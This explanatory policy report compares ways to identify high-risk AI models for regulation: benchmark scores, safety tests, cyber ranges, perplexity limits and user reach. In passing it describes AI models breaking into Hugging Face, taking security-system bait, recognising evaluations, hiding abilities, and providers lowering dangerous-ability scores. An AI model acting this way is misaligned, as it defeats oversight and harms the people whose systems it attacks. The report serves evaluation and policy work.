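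The calculation is useful even with poor figures, because it shows which assumptions the threshold depends on. If users find a reliable way around Alder's safeguards, the regulator can see that the 1% threshold is now too high. A capability threshold set without such a calculation gives the regulator no guidance on when to change it.

### One score from many benchmarks

To decide which models belong in its top tier, the EU needs a measure of general capability, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, developed one for the Joint Research Centre. It adapts a method by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto and has four steps:

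1. Run many models on the same benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four: MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten options each), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
2. Standardise the results. For each benchmark, subtract the average and divide by the spread, so that easy and hard tests are on one scale.
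3. Extract the common factor with *principal components analysis*, a statistical method that finds the combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most.
4. Choose a reference model and use its score as the cut-off.

Three invented models and two benchmarks are enough to show how this works:

| Model | Science | Programming | Science, standardised | Programming, standardised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
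| X | 40 | 50 | −1.22 | −1.41 | −1.87 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.37 |

The average is 60 in science and 70 in programming, and the standard deviations are 16.3 and 14.1. If we plot each model as a point, with its two standardised results as coordinates, principal components analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out. For two standardised benchmarks that tend to rise together, the line always runs at 45 degrees, so both benchmarks get the same weight. A model's score is its position along the line:

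Score = (science + programming) / √2

In this example, the line captures 93% of the variation between the models. If the authority chooses Y as its reference, the cut-off is 0.50, and both Y and Z count as having high-impact capabilities.

If Alder's new model gets 70 on both tests, its standardised results are 0.61 and 0, so its score is 0.43, just below the cut-off. Its plain average is the same as Y's, but ten extra points in programming count for more than ten in science because the models' programming scores vary less.

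With the four real benchmarks, each result written as a fraction of 1, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used GPT-4o as the reference for illustration, which gave a cut-off of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it. For some models, the result is the opposite of what the EU's compute threshold gives:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Score | At or above GPT-4o? |
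|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

The score thus catches the kind of efficient model that a compute threshold misses. It is also fairly cheap, because only models that pass the early tests would go on to the expensive ones. A provider would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if its model scored below 65%. Otherwise, it would run the science and mathematics tests, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. The large Llama model would drop out at the science test, where it scored 36%.

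Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors, typically of 2.5 percentage points, to the results. Only about nine of the 528 possible pairs of models changed places. The ranking as a whole therefore holds up well, but legal disputes will be about models near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have lifted it above GPT-4o. An authority should therefore re-examine models that score close to the cut-off.

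The first component explained 69% of the variation between the 33 models, so the score leaves out nearly a third of it. A model with average general ability that was unusually good at hacking would get an average score. Researchers also disagree about how many underlying abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to the different models and narrow sets of benchmarks the studies used.

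The cut-off is also meant to rise. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o for February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They want the authority to update benchmarks and thresholds every six months. This follows the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. But like a moving compute threshold, it could exempt Alder's model from the duties while the model can still attack the hospital.

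### Adding tests for harm

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study, addresses models with average general ability but one dangerous capability. It proposes a "dual trigger" that combines the general score with *safety benchmarks*, which test for specific harmful abilities and tendencies. Every general-purpose model would first take the inexpensive capability tests, along with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to more demanding tests, which could also cover hacking and help with weapons, if they scored above a minimum, showed warning signs, or were intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

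Vanschoren does not say whether a model must meet both triggers to get the label. But he includes the second because a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, which makes sense only if a bad safety result is enough by itself. The Act would allow this, since the Commission can designate models individually and may consider benchmarks in doing so.

However, the proposed order of tests leaves a gap, because the quick tests cover manipulation and loss of control but not hacking or weapons. Suppose Alder fine-tunes a mediocre model on research about pathogens and sells it as a writing assistant. The model's general score is low, it manipulates nobody, and Alder names no sensitive use, so nobody would test its knowledge of pathogens. A short screening test for each of the code of practice's four main risks would close most of this gap.

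Vanschoren considers safety benchmarks for hacking quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety datasets, but many test only a narrow point, and many of the questions may be unreliable because language models wrote them.

Safety benchmarks also mix what a model can do with what it has been trained to refuse, and a regulator should assess these separately. A model's refusal to help plan an attack reflects its training but doesn't show whether it could plan one. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to release a model from the top tier, so the AI Office can use a safety benchmark to help place Alder's model in that tier, but shouldn't remove the model because it scored well by refusing every request.

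### Five months to build, three days to test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a striking result for a dangerous-ability test on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concerns a *cyber range*, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing this one, called Zero Energy, and deliberately planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

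| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

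Progress had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six.

The conditions in Zero Energy favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, there was no security team to respond, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly notes that the result does not show a user of the public version could break into a real company.

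The test is still a good basis for a capability threshold. OpenAI's internal safety policy has one, called "Critical". A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra in this category, the first model to get the label. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. This amounts to a high-risk designation without legal force, in which OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it. The institute's results support OpenAI's judgement, which gives the public a better reason to believe it.

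To get from this ability to a risk, the AI Office would also have to know how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that it considers risky. One answer is also far from a completed attack. But a median cost of $168 will not deter many criminals, so much depends on the safeguards and the hospital's own defences.

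### Novices in a laboratory

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a computer, but in biology a person usually has to do the laboratory work, so testers need to measure how much the model helps that person, which they call *uplift*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. There was no significant difference in how many completed a core set of biology tasks, with 5.2% doing so with AI and 6.6% without.

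The trial is good evidence against inferring danger from a model's knowledge alone. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still not help a beginner whose cells keep dying. A regulator that designated models by their scores on a biology exam would probably overestimate how much they help novices.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect, however. Only about nine of the 153 people completed all the core tasks. The AI group would have had to succeed more than two and a half times as often as the other group for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of a novice's chances of success, which would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

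The models are also about 18 months old, and the participants were beginners, so we can learn little from the trial about a trained biologist using a model from late 2026. Regulators could ask for new trials, but a trial with this many people takes months, and developers will often have replaced the models by the time the results are out.

### A pass and a fail

A model that takes over the network in Zero Energy must have been able to do so under those conditions, but failure can have many causes besides a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and OpenAI had rated it below "Critical", yet it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Passing a dangerous-ability test is therefore a reasonable ground for designating a model as high-risk, but failing one is a much weaker ground for exempting it.

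A capable model can fail an evaluation because testers put in too little effort or used the wrong settings. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from last out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. The trial's results table also gives a small Llama 2 model 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, well above GPT-4o's 48%, which can't be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a demonstration with known faults, but an authority that relied on it would have exempted R1.

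Their remedy is a fixed procedure in which the regulator would specify the prompts, settings and number of runs, and provide software that applies them. If the regulator got a much better result than the provider reported using the same methods, the regulator's result would count. This works for comparing models, because the conditions are the same for all of them. Testing for dangerous abilities requires more, because the testers have to find out what a determined criminal could get from the model. They should have time to try different tools and agent software, and should publish how much time and money they spent, as the AI Security Institute did with its costs.

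A provider may also want its model to score low on the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and use statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. They add that a low score would damage the provider's reputation, which is a fair point for mathematics and programming, where customers compare results. But Alder wouldn't lose customers over a low score on making pathogens, so concern for its reputation wouldn't stop it from lowering its scores on dangerous abilities.

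A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is better behaved, which may well be true and fits its other results, but a model that recognised the bait would get the same result.

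Testers can make such tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can't be sure that these methods work, so the law should also require developers to monitor models in use. When measuring abilities, testers can train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do.

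### Results that come late

Nobody can test a model before it exists, and Recital 111 of the Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after its release. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the institute's results became public about two weeks after that. A law that designated models only after such a test would have put no duties on OpenAI during training, when the break-in at Hugging Face suggests duties are needed.

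Forecasting could give some warning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well agents will do on a test. Some predict the result directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as the common factor that Hobbhahn and colleagues use, and then use it to predict the result. An authority could use such forecasts to decide which models to test first, but forecasts can miss sudden changes. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its staff had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

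A developer can also act before the evidence is complete. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and further tests then confirmed it. A law could likewise apply the duties as soon as a provider can no longer show that its unfinished model is below the threshold. The provider would then have a reason to test early and thoroughly, because it would bear the burden of proof.

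### When every model passes

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version with 20 newer flaws. The model scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. An authority that looked only at the original score could not have known how much room for improvement was left.

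Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, which is probably too late. The best score on HumanEval in their results was 97%, so the rule would have kept the benchmark, even though they thought it might have stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. Errors in the answer key can also keep every model more than a point below 100%, and in such cases they would let the regulator lower the maximum.

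New tests are expensive, and a test that takes five months to build may be out of date the first time anyone uses it. Keeping the questions private slows this down, because developers can't train on them. But a provider can't then check its own model in advance, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public benchmarks if providers have to assess themselves. (The US government has refused to release information even about the outline of its voluntary testing framework.)

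Testers can learn more from an existing test by measuring how much effort a success takes. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one did it for 39% of the cost. The evaluation company Irregular instead divides its tasks by difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones, so stronger models could still score much higher. But both this model and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, and a legal threshold such as "solves hard tasks" would need a better scale.

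Saturation is a serious problem for the EU's top tier, which depends on identifying the most advanced models. It matters much less for a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to take over a well-defended network, because a test for that ability still gives the right result even if every new model passes it.

### Limits set by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure that reflects how well a model predicts text and avoids saturation. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should limit how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen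 as safety methods improved. Pachocki had put forward perplexity as the measure eight days earlier. Under his plan, developers would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It doesn't depend on a set of questions that models can exhaust, and measuring it requires no agent software or skilled testers. Developers can also forecast it before a training run. But it provides no human scale for setting a limit relative to people, because people are far worse than language models at predicting the next token. Someone would still have to decide which value counts as too much intelligence.

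Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected to loss (the logarithm of perplexity) as the basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which compare OpenAI's loss with an index of general capability that Anthropic uses:

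| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

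Kaplan also warns that a developer could change the figure through its choice of training data or test format. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying this "may be a more dangerous path". He gives strong evidence that loss misses much of a model's ability. The claim that reinforcement learning is more dangerous is less certain, but a limit would still create the incentive to use it, because developers will look for progress that the limit doesn't count.

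He would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is closer to what a regulator needs, since evading monitoring is a dangerous ability in itself. But the general capability measure depends on benchmarks, which will saturate, and the other two are harder to define than loss.

For now, nobody can compare the developers' figures. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the two curves fall. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that the result also depends on how text is split into tokens, but still considers the trend within one company useful. An authority could solve part of this if it kept a secret collection of new text, ran every developer's base model on it and calculated the loss per character instead of per token. That would require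 access to unreleased models. OpenAI's two essays name no outside body to check the figures, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

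## Reach as the test

Some harms depend heavily on a model's *reach*, meaning how many people and businesses use it, directly or through products built on it. Reach is the indicator for these harms. A mediocre model that would fail every hacking test can still do damage if it makes the same small mistake in millions of conversations. Training compute, test scores and perplexity don't measure this risk, because they are the same whether ten people use a model or 100 million do.

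### Harms that grow with use

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) trace these harms mainly to bias, by which they mean any tendency of a model to select information or frame a subject in a particular way. One biased answer hardly matters, but millions of them can reinforce a prejudice or shift a public debate. The study doesn't measure these effects, but other researchers have measured some of them in experiments.

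A widely used model can repeat the same bias across many decisions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) took more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put names associated with different groups on the CVs and had three language models find the best matches for each job. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. All three were adapted from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is tiny by current standards. A prejudiced recruiter affects one employer's applicants, but if Birch had built its hiring tool on one of these models, the same bias could have affected applicants to all of its customers.

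Shared failures are a related harm. Suppose a woman applies for ten jobs and each employer has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model and it gives her CV the same result each time, the chance is 30%. The average number of wrongful rejections is three in both cases, so a regulator who examined the employers one at a time would see no difference.

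Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The number of people who use one model can therefore understate how many decisions will go wrong in the same way, and special duties for the most popular model won't remove errors that its competitors share.

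The third harm is influence on opinion. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three language models, over five exchanges. Although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About 18 participants changing sides would produce that shift. If 10 million people had the same conversation with the same result, the equivalent number would be nearly 200,000. That is an upper bound more than a forecast, because most users don't spend five exchanges on an election, and the effect may fade before they vote.

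### One attacker is enough

Rare catastrophic misuse, such as an attack on a hospital, needs only one person with bad intentions and a capable enough model, whereas a model's bias does harm in proportion to the number of people it affects. If one user in a million would attempt such an attack, a chatbot with 50 million users has about 50 potential attackers, but they achieve nothing if it can't plan the attack. A far more capable model with 2,000 users probably has none, until somebody who wants to attack a hospital looks for the best model available. Attackers choose a model for its abilities, so a regulator can learn little about them from its average user.

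The break-in at Hugging Face is an extreme case. The internal research model that played the largest confirmed part in it had no customers, so any rule based on reach would have placed it in the lowest category.

Röttger and colleagues accept this limit, writing that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and they expect its harms to be less severe than those of dangerous abilities. But they think the harms from reach are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. Harms from reach also come from ordinary use, so a developer can't prevent them by refusing suspicious requests or banning suspicious accounts.

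### Whom to count

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis, but not reading an article that a model wrote or receiving an automated decision. They argue that counting such indirect exposure would put every internet user within reach of every major model and make the figure useless.

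This definition works well for influence on opinion but badly for biased decisions. If 20 recruiters at the supermarket use Birch's tool to rank 50,000 applicants, Alder's model gains 20 users, and the count excludes the applicants its bias could harm. An authority could get the number of ranked applicants from Birch. Röttger and colleagues also leave out models with few users in critical places, such as hospitals or financial systems, though they recognise that such models may pose a systemic risk.

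They would have companies report three figures for each model every month, and they would prefer to limit all three to users in the EU:

- the number of registered users who sent the model more than N requests through a chatbot or other interface
- the number of internet (IP) addresses that did so without registering
- the number of users who made more than N requests through an API.

They leave N open, but want it to be above 1, so that a single try doesn't count, and low enough to include casual users. Whichever company makes the model available to users would report the figures, whether or not it developed the model. If Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude to its own customers, for example, Amazon would report the figures for those customers. The authority would then add up each model's figures across all companies.

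The proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report only if it had enough users, probably thousands. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only above a much higher number of users, probably millions. Röttger and colleagues can't be more exact because companies publish very little about how many people use each model. They therefore suggest that companies start reporting several months before the authority sets the thresholds.

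Outsiders can't easily replace these reports. Downloads, news coverage and search volume reflect how well known a model is, but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys also work poorly, because most ChatGPT users don't know which model or version answers them.

Röttger and colleagues don't examine whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports, and they leave policymakers to decide whether reach should count at all. Regulating more companies would give the authority more work, and it would need expertise in social harms as well as in weapons and hacking. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a focus on bias could make the law more contentious where people see bias as political.

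### Ten thousand businesses

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model individually, and two of them concern reach. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The other is whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

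This presumption is much weaker than the one for compute, which puts a model in the top tier automatically. Having 10,000 business users meets just one criterion on a list that also covers a model's size, training and abilities, and the model enters the top tier only if the Commission decides to designate it. The provider can then request a reassessment after at least six months, and only for new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

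The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, also uses the figure of 10,000, but its test is harder to meet. According to the text on EUR-Lex, that law presumes that a platform is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has both 10,000 or more active business users a year and 45 million or more active end users a month. The AI Act counts registered business users whether or not they are active, and sets no minimum number of consumers. A provider could therefore reach 10,000 through free trial accounts unused since the first week. Each business also counts equally, whether it is a two-person design studio or a bank with 50,000 employees.

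It is also uncertain whether a widely used but unremarkable model can be in the top tier. Röttger and colleagues think it can, and Recital 111 supports them, since it names market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can't override an article. A provider with a popular, mediocre model would therefore have a serious argument against designation. The Commission could answer that Article 51 lets it designate a model for an impact equivalent to those capabilities, and that the word "impact" would add little if only the most capable models could qualify.

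### ChatGPT and the 45 million

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, regulates online services by reach. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must adjust the number to keep it at 10% if the population changes enough, according to the provision reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. By comparison, 10,000 businesses are about one in 3,000 of those in the EU.

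On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to get such a label (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. These risks are much closer to the harms that grow with use than are the four risks that the AI Act's code of practice puts first.

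OpenAI counts these users itself and publishes an average for each six-month period. The first two figures below are from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third is from Euronews (2025), the fourth is from the European Commission's list of designated services, and the last is from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Date | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
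|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| At designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI announced the figure of 120.4 million, far above the threshold, in October 2025, and the Commission took another ten months to designate ChatGPT. One difficulty was presumably how to classify it. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes it as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts and can search the web.

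The figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of its users, and that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat that doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission's decision doesn't seem to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system", but this is unsettled. They also note that the designation will let independent researchers request data from OpenAI, which could help them study bias in real use.

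The figures for other services on the Commission's list depend heavily on what each company counts. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold of 45 million, and 132.5 million visits by people who weren't logged in. The clothing retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its whole shop but only 26.8 million for goods from other sellers, so the choice of figure determines whether it is above the threshold. The Commission reserves the right to question the companies' methods. It can also remove a label, as it did in May 2025 for the adult site Stripchat, which had fallen below the threshold.

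Even if the Digital Services Act already covers popular chatbots, the AI Act may still need a reach indicator, because the Digital Services Act's label attaches to a service, not to the model behind it. Suppose that 40 companies build office assistants on Alder's model and each has 2 million users. An error in the model would affect up to 80 million people, but no single assistant comes near the 45 million threshold, and most aren't platforms or search engines anyway. Only a count of users across all the services built on the model would show how many people depend on it.

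### Counting Alder's users

Suppose that Alder offers its model in three ways. It runs its own chatbot, it sells access through an API to 2,000 companies, and it publishes the weights for download. If everyone reported as Röttger and colleagues propose, the figures for one month in the EU might look like this (all of them invented):

| Source of the figure | Reported users |
|---|---|
| Alder: registered chatbot users | 6.0 million |
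| Alder: chatbot users without an account, by IP address | 1.0 million |
| Alder: API customers | 0.002 million |
| API customers: users of their own products | 8.0 million |
| Other companies that host the downloaded model | 1.5 million |
| **Total** | **16.5 million** |

Some of these users appear twice. Suppose 3 million people use both Alder's chatbot and another company's product built on the API, and 0.5 million use both the chatbot and a downloaded copy hosted elsewhere. Suppose also that 0.4 million of the IP addresses belong to people Alder has already counted, for instance because they opened the chatbot on a phone without logging in. Removing these repeats lowers the total to 12.6 million.

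The reported total also omits some users. Alder's API customers that are too small to have to report serve 0.7 million people, and another 0.3 million use copies that individuals or small firms run on their own machines. The true total is therefore 13.6 million, and the reported one is about 21% too high. If the threshold were 15 million, the reported total would exceed it even though the true total does not.

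Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible. That may be right if few people use the same model through several products, but nobody has measured how many do. Companies could identify the repeats only by comparing their customer lists, which would be bad for privacy. A survey could instead ask people which products they use, since they may not know which models they use. The authority could then work out the overlap from the answers. Röttger and colleagues also expect a few models to have many millions of users and most to have very few, so an error of 21% would change the result only for a model near the threshold.

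Relying on Alder's own records would cause a larger error. Those records show about 7 million users, roughly half the true number, because they list each API customer as one user however many people it serves. The undercount would be worst for a company that sold only API access. If Alder had the same 2,000 API customers but no chatbot, it would report 2,000 users for a model that more than 8 million people use.

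The result is different again under Annex XIII. The law presumes a high impact at 10,000 business users, so Alder's 2,000 API customers wouldn't be enough. Suppose that 9,000 firms also pay for a business version of the chatbot. The two lists add up to 11,000, which is above the threshold, but if 1,500 firms are on both, there are only 9,500 different businesses. Firms that downloaded the weights without registering don't count, even if they depend on the model most.

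### Growth, popularity and versions

The most obvious objection to reach is that nobody knows it before release. That would rule out using reach to detect dangerous abilities, because one early user could do the damage. It matters less for bias and influence, which do much harm only when a model has many users, so a duty that starts when the users arrive can still be in time. But the duty has to start quickly, and a six-month average lags behind rapid growth such as that of ChatGPT search, whose reported number of users almost quadrupled between October 2024 and March 2025. If a service grows steadily from 30 million users to 60 million over six months, its average at the end is only 45 million.

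A provider can also often predict a model's reach. When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, it already knows how many people use ChatGPT. A law could apply the duties before release whenever a model is about to replace one above the threshold. Recital 111 leaves room for this because it allows thresholds to reflect how a provider will market a model and how many users it "may affect". The late start remains a problem when a new company's first product suddenly becomes popular, and when weights are published, because Alder can't correct other people's copies.

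Companies may also complain that a reach threshold penalises popularity. A careful developer could take on extra duties because it attracted more customers, while a careless competitor with few customers would have none. This is reasonable for harms that grow with use, because the same bias does a thousand times as much harm in a model with a thousand times as many users. But popularity doesn't always bring money. A non-profit foundation runs Wikipedia, which is on the Commission's list with 151.1 million users.

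The complaint is more convincing about the duties themselves. Protecting a model from thieves, as Article 55 requires, does little good if the model is weaker than ones anybody can download. Of the code of practice's four main risks, only harmful manipulation depends much on reach. Röttger and colleagues, working from the third draft of the code, found most of the duties general enough to cover bias as well. But a duty that can cover bias doesn't oblige a company to look for it. A reach threshold would make more sense with duties of its own, such as testing for bias in the EU's languages, publishing the results and warning business customers before a model changes.

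Röttger and colleagues would count each version of a model separately, so a provider could also stay below the threshold by splitting its users across versions. If the threshold were 5 million and Alder had 12 million users, it could offer three slightly different versions to 4 million people each. This might happen unintentionally, since developers often update their models and many chatbots choose a version for each request. If a chatbot does the latter, the same person could be counted for all three versions.

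The authority could follow the Commission's rule that a provider's later changes belong to the same model, and add up the users of all versions that came from one training run. Alder's three versions would then have 12 million users between them. A smaller model that Alder trained separately would still have its own count, even if it used much the same data and made many of the same mistakes. The Digital Services Act avoids the problem for chatbots by counting the users of the service, whichever model answers them. An authority could do the same for Alder's chatbot and add up the versions only for products that other companies build, where a shared error would otherwise be hardest to notice.

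## Developer size, combined tests and who decides

Any rule about models, whether it measures compute, test scores or users, needs a way to tell one model from the next. A legislator could avoid this problem by regulating companies instead. If Alder spreads 12 million users over three versions of its model, it is still one company with one set of financial accounts.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for basing regulation on the developer. As an illustration, they suggest a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier.

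Alder's duties would then extend to everything risky that it does, including things that a rule about single models would miss:

- A foreign government steals a training method from Alder and uses it to build a dangerous model of its own.
- An employee sabotages the software that Alder uses to monitor its models.
- Alder runs hundreds of small models together on one task. Each is below the compute threshold, but the group can do what none of them could do alone.
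- Alder has a capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about pathogens and a weak model that does. Neither is a serious threat until somebody connects them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the way American law treats medicines and banks. A regulator can approve each drug individually, because little the manufacturer does later will make a pill already on the shelf more dangerous. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank's own controls fail, which is why much of financial law regulates the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, since it keeps changing its models after release and uses some of them to build or monitor others.

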